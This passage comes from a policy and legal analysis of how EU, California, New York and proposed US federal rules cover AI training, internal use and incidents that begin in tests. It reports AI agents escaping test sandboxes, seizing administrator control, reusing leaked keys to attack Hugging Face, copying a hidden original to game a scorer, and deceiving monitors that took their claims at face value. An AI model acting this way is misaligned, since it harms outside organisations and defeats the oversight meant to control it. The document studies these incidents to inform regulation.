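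The companies report that models already do much of this work. According to Transformer, Anthropic stated in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of its internal code. OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months, which means the share must have started at 1 per cent or less. Both figures are self-reported, and each company decided what to count. They are also weak evidence of who directs the research, since an engineer may specify and check every line a model writes.

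The OpenAI breach shows how training can strengthen behaviour that nobody intended. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full marks, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later found that such cheating had increased during the training runs that contributed to the incident. Problems can also pass from one model to another through leftover files. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found a key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control.

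Developers also use models to supervise models. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was analysing. Its summary of the proposed change to Hugging Face's code did not make clear that the change was malicious. Anthropic tested a new monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript and found that the monitor would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's repeated statements that nothing was real.

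None of these incidents involved sabotage of a successor, so the case for this second kind of harm still depends largely on prediction. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise in its four incidents, and the OpenAI agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. Duties at release are also more useful against this kind of harm, because the successor reaches the market and the developer can test it first. But such tests can fail. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as that of Mythos 5.

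### Objections

Nobody has reported mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss caused by an unreleased model. The known losses are stolen data and credentials, damaged systems and the cost of investigation. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the breach. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, described an agent that "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). This is a good answer to the claim that catastrophe has already happened, but a weaker one to the concern about future models, because the outside investigators were not asked whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

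Defenders of the present rules can also point out that the breaches happened in tests designed to find dangerous abilities, and Anthropic believes the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three breaches it studied in depth. A developer has to remove the filters to measure what a model can do, and a law that discouraged such tests could leave everyone less safe. This risk is a reason to design any new duty carefully, perhaps by regulating how developers contain their tests rather than whether they may run them.

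But some of the incidents happened during work that wasn't meant to find dangers. The agents that first left notes on OpenAI's package service had ordinary training tasks, such as filling in a spreadsheet. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research project used login tokens belonging to Hugging Face users to create a repository on the site. The exercise that ended with the GitHub post involved training a small language model efficiently. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

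Computer-crime and liability law apply even where AI law does not. Criminal law fits these cases poorly, because unauthorised-access offences usually require a person who intended the access. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. A victim suing for negligence would not need to prove intent, and the prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to contain their tests. But victims have to know about the harm before they can sue, and at least two of the organisations that Claude models broke into did not know until Anthropic told them. Damages are also paid after the harm has happened, and a large enough loss could exceed what any company can pay.

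Finally, both companies stopped work without an order from a regulator. Anthropic halted all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs that a model might have reached the internet, and later paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning runs on hold for longer. These decisions were costly and show that a developer can act quickly once it recognises a problem.

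OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and it paused its training only after another company had suffered the damage. A company that pauses voluntarily also decides when to resume and what to tell the public. OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened, according to Transformer, and in the meantime had publicly celebrated the same model's success in mathematics.

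## Training, research and internal use under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does not state explicitly whether it covers a model that a developer uses only inside its own company. California's SB 53 mentions internal use, but in the EU the answer depends on reading several provisions together, and commentators disagree about it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the Act doesn't cover models they keep in-house. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on the Chinese business-news site Huxiu, argues that the Act's definitions exclude unreleased models and calls this a loophole.

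Whether the Act covers a model that nobody ever markets is a separate question from what a provider must do while training a model the Act does cover. Even if the Act does not cover unmarketed models, a developer can have substantial obligations while training a model that it does cover.

### What the text provides

Article 2(1), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, lists who the Act covers. Point (a) covers providers who place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service in the EU, and providers who place general-purpose models on the EU market. Point (b) covers deployers in the EU, meaning people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. Point (c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Most of the dispute about internal use arises because the list mentions general-purpose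 models only in point (a), and only in connection with placing them on the market.

The AI Act's research exemption, Article 2(6), applies only to systems and models built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development work on systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service".

Article 2(6) depends on a system's purpose, while Article 2(8) depends on timing. If a company spends four months training a model and then gives it to its engineers in Europe as a coding assistant, Article 2(8) can cover the training but not the engineers' later use, because by then the company has put a system into service. Article 2(6) doesn't cover that use either, because the company did not build the assistant solely for science.

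Article 2(8) also has limits. Under the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, developers must still obey other EU law, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company that tests a hiring system on real applicants therefore cannot rely on the exemption.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, in Article 3(63), also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (SpringLex, 2024). It is unclear how this applies to a model that a company never markets. The exclusion might cover such a model permanently, so that the Act never treats it as a general-purpose model, or it might cover only models that a company plans to market.

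Under Recital 97, model duties generally begin when the provider places the model on the market. If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and then markets that system or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market", in the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. The duties should not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes", provided that these are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Models with systemic risk, however, should always be subject to the relevant duties because of the harm they could do.

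### Four readings that cover internal use

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of Article 2(1) under which it covers internal use. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and wrote the memorandum for a legal commentary whose editors had not yet reviewed it.

The most direct reading that applies the Act to internal use relies on the term "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union". The Act does not define "supply", but in other EU product laws it means making something available. On this reading, a company that gives its Dublin staff access to an unreleased coding agent would be putting the agent into service. The Act's definition of an AI system does not distinguish between internal and external users.

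On a bolder reading, internal use could count as "placing on the market". That term requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", another phrase the Act does not define. The European Commission's handbook on product rules, the Blue Guide, interprets commercial activity as providing goods in a business context, and a 2023 EU regulation extends a similar phrase to goods for use in a trader's own business. If the AI Act meant the same, a company could place a model on the market without offering it to anyone. Pistillo adds that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. However, that example has to be consistent with Recital 97, so it can hardly cover every internal process. Pistillo doubts that the reading fits the natural meaning of the words, and it would leave little difference between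 placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

On the reading based on point (b), a company whose staff in the EU use an internal system is a deployer there, wherever it built the system. Point (c) reaches furthest. On Pistillo's reading, the Act would apply even if a laboratory outside Europe ran an AI research system entirely on its own premises and sent the results to colleagues in Paris to build on, because those colleagues would be using the output in the Union.

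But these readings are mainly about AI systems, and bringing a system under the Act may not achieve much. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that the strictest duties for permitted systems apply to high-risk uses such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure, and that most AI falls into a minimal-risk group. An agent that writes training code isn't on the high-risk list. The duties aimed at large-scale harm apply to providers of general-purpose models, so the most important question is whether internal use brings the model under the Act as well as the system.

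### Whether the model is covered too

The articles themselves suggest that it does not. Article 2(1)(a) uses "putting into service" for systems but not for models, and a court could well conclude that the drafters left models out on purpose. The definition in Article 3(63) and the general rule in Recital 97 support that conclusion. Huxiu's article combines the definitions of model, provider and placing on the market, and concludes that the duties on documentation, testing, incident reports and security apply only once the model has reached the market.

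Pistillo's main reply uses the sentence in Recital 97 about models built into systems. The argument has four steps:

1. The models that frontier companies use internally are usually general-purpose models.
2. To do useful work, such a model needs software, tools and permissions around it, and these make it part of an AI system.
3. When the company gives staff in the EU access to that system, it puts the system into service.
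4. Recital 97 then treats the model as placed on the market, so the model duties apply.

Pistillo also argues that if internal use brought systems under the Act, but not general-purpose models, the Act would cover an internal system built on a weak, narrow model and exclude the model most able to cause large-scale harm.

The first two steps are strong factual claims. A file of weights cannot edit code or start a training run until someone connects it to other software. The words "for own use" support the third step well, as long as the use takes place in the Union. The fourth step is the weakest part of the argument.

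A recital has less force than an article. The EU's Court of Justice accepts that a recital can help to interpret a rule, but not that it can override the rule's wording. Pistillo relies on that limit to reject a broad reading of Recital 109, on scientific research. A company could use the same limit against Pistillo and argue that if Article 2(1)(a) requires a model to be placed on the market, a recital cannot extend the Act to models that have not been. A reasonable reply is that Recital 97 explains what "placed on the market" means and so does not contradict the article, but no court is known to have accepted this.

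The other difficulty is the exception for purely internal processes, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The words "in any case" suggest that it overrides the sentence about models built into systems. It would probably cover a small model that summarises staff meetings. A coding agent that writes most of the software a company sells is harder to classify. The company could claim that the agent isn't essential because its programmers could do the work themselves, and the regulator could reply that the programmers no longer do that work.

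The sentence on systemic risk should settle this point for the most capable models, since it withdraws the concession from them. A company's one remaining argument would be that its unmarketed model is excluded by Article 3(63) and is therefore not a general-purpose model at all, with or without systemic risk. Recital 97 weakens this argument because it limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, and a model that does a company's daily programming has another purpose.

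The Act is therefore better read as covering a systemic-risk model once staff in the EU use it for ordinary work. The case for coverage is weaker for smaller models, and it is weak for any model used only outside the Union. Kwon and Casper also think that most general-purpose models used internally would be covered, but they rely on the same argument from Recital 97, so their agreement adds little independent support.

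### What counts as scientific research

A company might instead claim that its internal model is exempt as a research tool under Article 2(6). Pistillo thinks few would qualify, because the model must be both built and used solely for scientific research. Recital 25 separates scientific research from product-oriented research, but the Act defines neither. Product-oriented research is exempt only until the company markets the result or puts it into service.

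Pistillo borrows a distinction between scientific research and product-oriented research from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes trials in a pilot plant to scale up production. Applied to AI, the comparison suggests considering the work's scale and purpose.

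Some safety research would meet both criteria. Researchers build "model organisms", which are models they deliberately train to have a flaw, such as a hidden objective, so that they can study it in isolation. They also train models so that they can study how the internal calculations produce an answer. But a system that makes a company's chips run more efficiently, or finds better training methods for its next commercial model, would be doing product-oriented research. On this reading, using AI to speed up commercial AI development falls outside the exemption.

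The comparison helps resolve clear cases but probably not disputed ones. Scale is a poor guide, as Pistillo concedes, because the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and is still used for science. The EU's data-protection regulation also supports a broad reading of scientific research that includes technological development and privately funded work. Purpose can be uncertain too, since a laboratory may discover a learning method out of curiosity and build a product on it a year later.

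Another problem is that Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", so it is unclear how the exemption applies when a company puts an ordinary general-purpose model into a system it built only for scientific research. The company might claim the exemption for the system even though the model has many other uses.

Official guidance could reduce this uncertainty. The Commission planned several sets of guidelines for 2026, and interested groups asked it to clarify the research exemptions, according to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines implementing AI Act*. Those requests especially concerned pre-clinical research and medical products, so any clarification may not help AI laboratories much. As of December 2026, no known amendment, court ruling or Commission decision has settled whether the Act covers internal use.

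### What a provider owes during training

The second question concerns models the Act does cover, usually because the developer plans to sell them in the EU. Pistillo warns against confusing the two questions, since a duty to manage risk before release doesn't show that the Act covers models that are never released.

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, keep it secure, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from its development. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, published in July 2025, sets out in more detail how to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds providers either way. The European Commission (2025) explained that models on the market before 2 August 2025 come under the Act only from 2 August 2027.

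The code requires signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before the model reaches the market. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission regards the lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, and continuing through all later development and use.

Several of the code's measures would affect daily work in a laboratory. Measure 1.2 requires new evaluations at certain points, such as when the training compute, inference compute or tools available to the model change. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. For example, if tests halfway through training show that a model can plan and run attacks on computer networks, the signatory has to decide at that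 point, not at launch, whether to continue. The code also counts the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

However, the signatory makes that decision by its own standards, because Measure 4.1 lets each company define its risk levels and how much risk it will accept. Kwon and Casper worry that a company could describe its internal environment as low-risk and apply weaker safeguards there. A company must reassess a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that changes have materially undermined the model's earlier safety case. If an internal model improves slightly every week, the company may judge each change too small to require reassessment, even though the changes together make the model much more capable.

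Article 2(8) seems to contradict the duties in Article 55, because it excludes development before release from the Act. The two are consistent if Article 2(8) means only that development alone does not trigger the Act, and Article 55 determines what the company should have done during development once it places the model on the market. On this reading, a company that releases a model must be able to show how it managed the risks of developing it, but a company that abandons the model halfway through training has no such duty. A company planning a release therefore has a strong reason to manage those risks during training, because it cannot go back and test the model at an earlier stage. But the regulator may be unable to enforce these duties until the model is released.

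The regulator, the Commission's AI Office, receives relatively little information before a model is released. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of discovering that a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, as WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. They may argue at the same time that the model is not dangerous. Signatories to the code also produce a Safety and Security Framework, which describes at a high level how the company handles risk but need not reveal what any particular internal model can do.

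The detailed document is the Model Report, which contains test results and describes the model's capabilities. It must also describe how the company has used the model, including any use in developing or supervising other models, and outline the company's plans for developing the model further over the next six months. This would be valuable information about internal use, but the company has to provide the report only when it places the model on the market.

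Providers must, however, report incidents throughout a model's life cycle, so a covered model can cause a reportable security breach before its release. The AI Office can also demand documents from providers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, but it has to know what to ask for. Kwon and Casper conclude that European regulators may see a company's general policy and any eventual accident, but not the capabilities of the models it uses internally in between.

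### Three examples

Suppose a company in California trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP between January and May, and opens it to customers in Germany in September. Training alone does not bring the company under the Act. But the model exceeds the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so the company should notify the Commission well before September and assess the risks while it trains the model. If it has signed the code, it must also provide a Model Report at launch. If it cancels the launch in June, the Commission may already have the notification and the framework, but would probably have no further duty to enforce against the company.

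Suppose the company keeps the model in San Francisco, lets only American staff use it and never sells it. It has not placed a model on the market or put a system into service in the EU, so the model duties do not apply. If the staff send the model's findings to colleagues in Paris, Article 2(1)(c) may cover the system. Recital 97 would still not make the model duties apply, because the company has neither marketed the system nor put it into service in the EU.

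The model in San Francisco could still harm people in Europe, for example by breaking into a hospital's network over the internet. The systemic-risk rules address this kind of risk, and preventing such harm is part of the Act's purpose, so the territorial limit is a loophole for this model. Closing the loophole would be hard because the EU would have to regulate what American staff do in an American laboratory and would have few ways to check.

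The position changes if the company gives 40 engineers in Dublin access to the same model as a coding agent, because it has then put a system into service for its own use in the Union. Under Recital 97, the model counts as placed on the market, and the exception for purely internal processes does not apply because the model poses systemic risk. Neither research exemption applies, since the engineers are using a working system to build products. The Act is more likely to cover this than any other form of internal use.

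It is also easy to avoid. The company can block access from its European offices, losing only the help the agent would have given 40 engineers. The model would be just as capable, and the American staff could keep using it. If the Commission enforced the broad reading strictly, companies might move internal use out of Europe, which would not make that use any safer.

### The Hugging Face breach

If GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model in the July 2026 breach, was on the EU market, the life-cycle duties applied to OpenAI's own use of it, including tests with the filters switched off. It is less clear whether they applied to the unreleased research model. OpenAI was testing that model, so the exemption in Article 2(8) may apply. The exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, but that limit probably doesn't help the regulator, because OpenAI intended the test to stay inside a sandbox. There is also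 no public evidence that staff in the EU used the model. The Commission might still argue that it was a version of a marketed model if the two came from the same pre-training run. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable under the Act and notes that OpenAI did disclose it to the AI Office, but warns that future incidents may not be reportable. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument that it didn't have to report the breach to the AI Office.

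## Training and internal use under American laws and bills

Unlike the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mention internal use explicitly, but they don't treat it as deployment. SB 53 defines "deploy" as letting a third party use, modify or copy a frontier model or combine it with other software (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A company that gives a new model to 5,000 of its own engineers has therefore not deployed it. Lending a model to an outside laboratory mainly for testing doesn't count as deployment either. New York's wording is nearly identical, according to Kwon and Casper.

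The public report on each new model is due only when the developer deploys it, so a model that stays inside the company never needs one. Other duties start earlier. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins a training run that it intends to take past the compute threshold. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also covers risks from a model's development, storage and internal use. The risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

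SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a written plan for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must address internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and explain how the company protects unreleased weights from theft. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to assess a model or notify the state before starting a training run.

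These duties apply only to the company that trained the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that businesses that only use, license or host another company's model are not frontier developers under the New York act. A bank could run someone else's frontier model throughout its trading systems without having any of these duties. New York's act also applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A model trained in San Francisco and used only there would fall under California's law but not New York's.

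### What depends on the word "extensively"

In both states, the framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Neither state defines "extensively", but only this review depends on the word. Large developers must manage the risks of internal use, and send summaries of their assessments to the state, even if the use is not extensive.

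Whether a planned use is extensive therefore mainly affects when the company reviews the risks. If the use is extensive, the company has to review them as part of deciding whether to go ahead. Otherwise it can start using the model and review them later.

A company can define "extensive use" in its own framework, but SB 53 then requires it to follow that framework. If it defines extensive use as access by more than 100 employees, it must do the review before giving a 101st employee access. A competitor could set the threshold at half its workforce and also comply. The number of employees with access would also be a poor measure of risk. Only a few people at OpenAI used the research model involved in the Hugging Face breach, but it was running as more than a thousand agents.

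### What the state receives

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. New York will also require quarterly summaries. Developers in both states must report critical safety incidents, and California's reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use.

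Neither state automatically receives the test results behind a summary, a list of the models a company uses internally, or a record of how those models have changed. Kwon and Casper found no independent way for either state to check a summary. Read literally, California's requirement covers only assessments that the company has made. A company that assessed a model in January and not again before April would have nothing newer to summarise.

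One AI science adviser at the California office reviews these documents, according to Transformer. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53, told Transformer that the laws set no minimum standard for a company's safety practices. The article's conclusion that companies can write more or less what they want is slightly overstated, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable. A company can still legally send a vague summary. New York may be able to demand more, since its Department of Financial Services will be able to issue regulations.

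The public sees even less. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made companies publish their internal-use assessments. Legislators dropped this requirement in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The public also cannot obtain the incident reports through public-records requests (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027 the office must publish an annual report of anonymised, combined incident information, but there are so few frontier developers that the office may have to omit most of the useful detail to avoid identifying them.

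### Three gaps, and a model that changes every day

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the regulation of internal use: unclear scope, assessments made at a single point in time, and regulators' inability to see which models exist. The word "extensively," for example, leaves the scope unclear.

To illustrate the problem with fixed assessments, they describe a system that a company assesses in January and then changes daily throughout February by fine-tuning it and connecting it to new tools. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let each developer set out in its framework when a model has changed enough to require disclosure, so the company may judge each change too small to matter, as it may under the EU's code of practice.

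Suppose the model succeeds in 20 per cent of simulated break-ins when the company tests it in early January. The company then updates it every working day, and each update adds half a percentage point. The company's framework requires a new assessment whenever a single update adds five points or more. After 40 working days the model succeeds 40 per cent of the time, but no update has required an assessment. The company's summary at the end of March can still describe the January model.

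The company could avoid this by comparing each version with the last one it assessed. In the example, it would then have to reassess the model after ten working days. But it would need to test the model often enough to notice the change. One internal model can also split into several versions that develop separately.

The regulators' lack of information is harder to fix. Customers and outside researchers may notice a problem with a public model, but an internal model may have neither. Employees can tell regulators about problems, but SB 53's whistleblower rules protect only those responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and legislators removed the protection for contractors. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower provisions in the RAISE Act.

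Sometimes the company doesn't know that its own systems caused an incident either. OpenAI took about a week after the attack on Hugging Face to work out that its own agents were responsible, so it could not have told the state any sooner, even under a duty to report known incidents.

Kwon and Casper base their analysis on the wording of the laws as of January 2026. They show what companies could do without breaking the law, but not that any company has deliberately used these gaps.

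### Would the state laws have required a report of the breach?

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

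The deception category excludes tests designed to elicit that behaviour. The other three have no exception for tests, but they probably don't cover the Hugging Face breach, which injured nobody and caused known losses far below $1 billion.

The best argument that California required a report is that the agents deceived OpenAI. The exclusion might not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of the company. But the state would have to show that the agents did deceive OpenAI, rather than just exploit a badly protected service, and that catastrophic risk had materially increased. Mackenzie Arnold, an AI law and policy specialist quoted in Transformer, concluded that the breach seemingly was not reportable under the California, New York or Illinois laws.

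California legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also attributes this change to opponents' concerns. In the law's findings, the legislature says that prompt reporting should tell the authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A model that escapes its developer's control is such a risk even if it injures no one, so the injury condition is a loophole for such escapes.

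A defender of the condition could point to another finding, which describes incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's "post-deployment impacts". But the legislature also required the reporting form to record whether an incident involved internal use, so it must have expected reports about models that companies had not deployed.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Four bills in Congress would add federal rules. None had become law by December 2026.

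The oldest of these bills is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S.2938, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The bill's definition of developers includes people who design, own or substantially modify an advanced system. Developers would have to take part in the programme and provide code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system.

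The bill defines deployment as releasing a system or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban does not apply to a model that stays inside the company. A developer that refused to hand over a model's weights could not sell the model, but the ban would not stop it from using the model to write the code for a successor.

The duty to take part in the programme is broader. Kwon and Casper think it arguably covers a model used only for internal research, if such research counts as use in interstate or foreign commerce. But they warn that a company could ignore it for years without being caught, because officials can't request materials from a developer they don't know about.

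The programme would test for scheming and loss of control, both of which can happen before release, so the gap in the ban is a loophole for internal use. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and there is no sign that it has advanced since.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. Lieu wanted to give the federal government "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). The bill would require covered companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After an incident, the department could order a proportionate response, including a shutdown.

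The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to large companies that make a powerful AI system available to third parties. A company that used such a system only internally would have no duties under the bill.

The bill is less clear about a company that sells one system and keeps a stronger one for itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties. However, the bill defines "covered technology" only by the cost of the computing power used to develop a system. A company that qualifies because of its public product would therefore arguably have to be able to shut down its unreleased systems too. The department could settle this when it updates the definitions of covered companies and technology, which the bill requires it to do every year.

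The bill doesn't give the department the same instruction for the definition of an incident, which contains the exclusion for tests. A covered incident can be sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. These count only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses.

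TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* pointed out that the breach that helped prompt the bill might therefore not qualify. Arguably it would, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and a test is hardly controlled once its agents are attacking another company over the internet. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that its agents were still doing the exercise it had set them.

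The sponsors did not write the exclusion with this breach in mind. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach and eight days before OpenAI publicly identified its models' role, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

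### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has the most detailed provisions on internal use. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Much of its wording resembles that of SB 53, but several changes would narrow the gaps in the state laws.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a large developer's framework to cover how the developer decides whether to use a model internally, even if the use is not extensive. It would also require large developers to register with the Department of Commerce before developing or operating a frontier model, and to send the department quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use.

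The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess how they manage risk, including the risks of internal use. This organisation could demand unredacted records and access to systems. It would report at least every six months. It would also report within seven days of concluding that new capabilities or material changes had invalidated an earlier finding that the developer's safeguards were adequate. In the example of the model that changes every day, the assessor could act in February instead of waiting for the next summary, if it was monitoring the changes.

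The bill makes loss of control reportable even if nobody is hurt and even if it happens during a test, though the deception category keeps its exception for tests designed to elicit deception. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident once they had enough facts to reasonably believe it had occurred.

On 5 July 2026, OpenAI staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. If that counted as loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, a report would have been due by 8 July, two days before an agent found the Hugging Face credentials. Even if the event had been reportable in California, the state's 15-day limit would have allowed OpenAI to wait until 20 July. However, the FRONTIER Act doesn't define loss of control, so a company might argue that it had lost control of a server and not of the model.

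The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, after which the final order could be renewed. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer couldn't escape the order by using the suspended model to train a replacement.

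These powers require an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the bill's threshold for deaths and property damage is almost the same as SB 53's. An attack on the scale of the Hugging Face breach might be reportable without justifying an emergency order. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both House bills as introduced, this clause could block some shutdown orders under the AI Kill Switch Act.

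### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress or the government sets up a federal agency to protect the public from AI risks.

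A ban on release would not by itself restrict internal use, and the ban in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does not. The pause would restrict training, but its effect on finished models that a company was already using internally is less certain, because running a model is not necessarily developing one.

The criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. The ban's scope depends on whether a system has to meet every criterion. If one were enough, the ban might cover models that companies already use, since OpenAI's agents broke into secured systems in July.

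### How far each law and bill reaches

The table shows American laws and bills as of December 2026. The last column concerns an incident like the Hugging Face breach, in which agents leave a test and attack an outside organisation without injuring anyone.

| Law or bill | Status | Training run | Internal use | Incident that begins in a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Partly: starting a large run makes a company a frontier developer, but the run needs no prior assessment | Yes, for large developers: risk management and confidential summaries | Probably not reportable unless the deception category applies |
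| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Partly: large developers must register before developing a frontier model in the state | Yes, much as in California, if the model has a link to New York | Probably not reportable, for similar reasons |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced; no known progress | Arguably, through the duty to provide materials on request | Arguably covered by the same duty, but not by the ban on deployment | The ban does not apply if the model stays in the developer's custody |
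| AI Kill Switch Act | In House committee | No specific duty | Probably not, though the definitions leave room for argument | Probably excluded as structured testing |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced; revision under discussion | Yes: registration and possible emergency orders | Yes: summaries, outside assessment and possible emergency orders | Probably reportable as loss of control |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced | Yes, during the pause on advanced development | Uncertain for models already trained | No reporting duty in Crowell & Moring's account |

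### Should tests be exempt?

The AI Kill Switch Act gives no reason for excluding tests. The most likely reason is that attaching legal duties to red-teaming could discourage companies from doing it. Kwon and Casper warn more generally that badly written rules could burden legitimate research and deter useful experiments.

Another, practical reason for excluding tests is that a good red team produces bad behaviour on purpose. If testers persuaded a model to resist shutdown 300 times in a week, the government would learn very little about danger to the public from 300 incident reports. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an incident also allows the government to order a shutdown, so without some exclusion, a company that tested its product thoroughly could give officials grounds to take it off the market.

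These are good reasons to exempt misbehaviour that stays inside a test, but they don't apply once a model has left the test and attacked someone else. The attack does the same harm whether the company was testing the model or using it for ordinary work. The bill is meant to give the government authority over rogue models, so the exclusion is a loophole if it covers escapes, but not if it covers only models that resist shutdown inside a sealed environment.

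The sponsors could keep the protection for testers but end it when a system leaves the controlled environment or affects a third party. They would also need to define the phrase "other structured testing" or delete it. California's exception for tests is already narrower, because it covers only deception that the test was designed to elicit.

A duty to report only escapes would probably discourage little testing. Developers already have strong reasons to find out what a model can do before they sell it, and a confidential report costs little compared with a large test. But nobody appears to have measured the effect, and a company might still fear that its report would lead to an investigation or a lawsuit.

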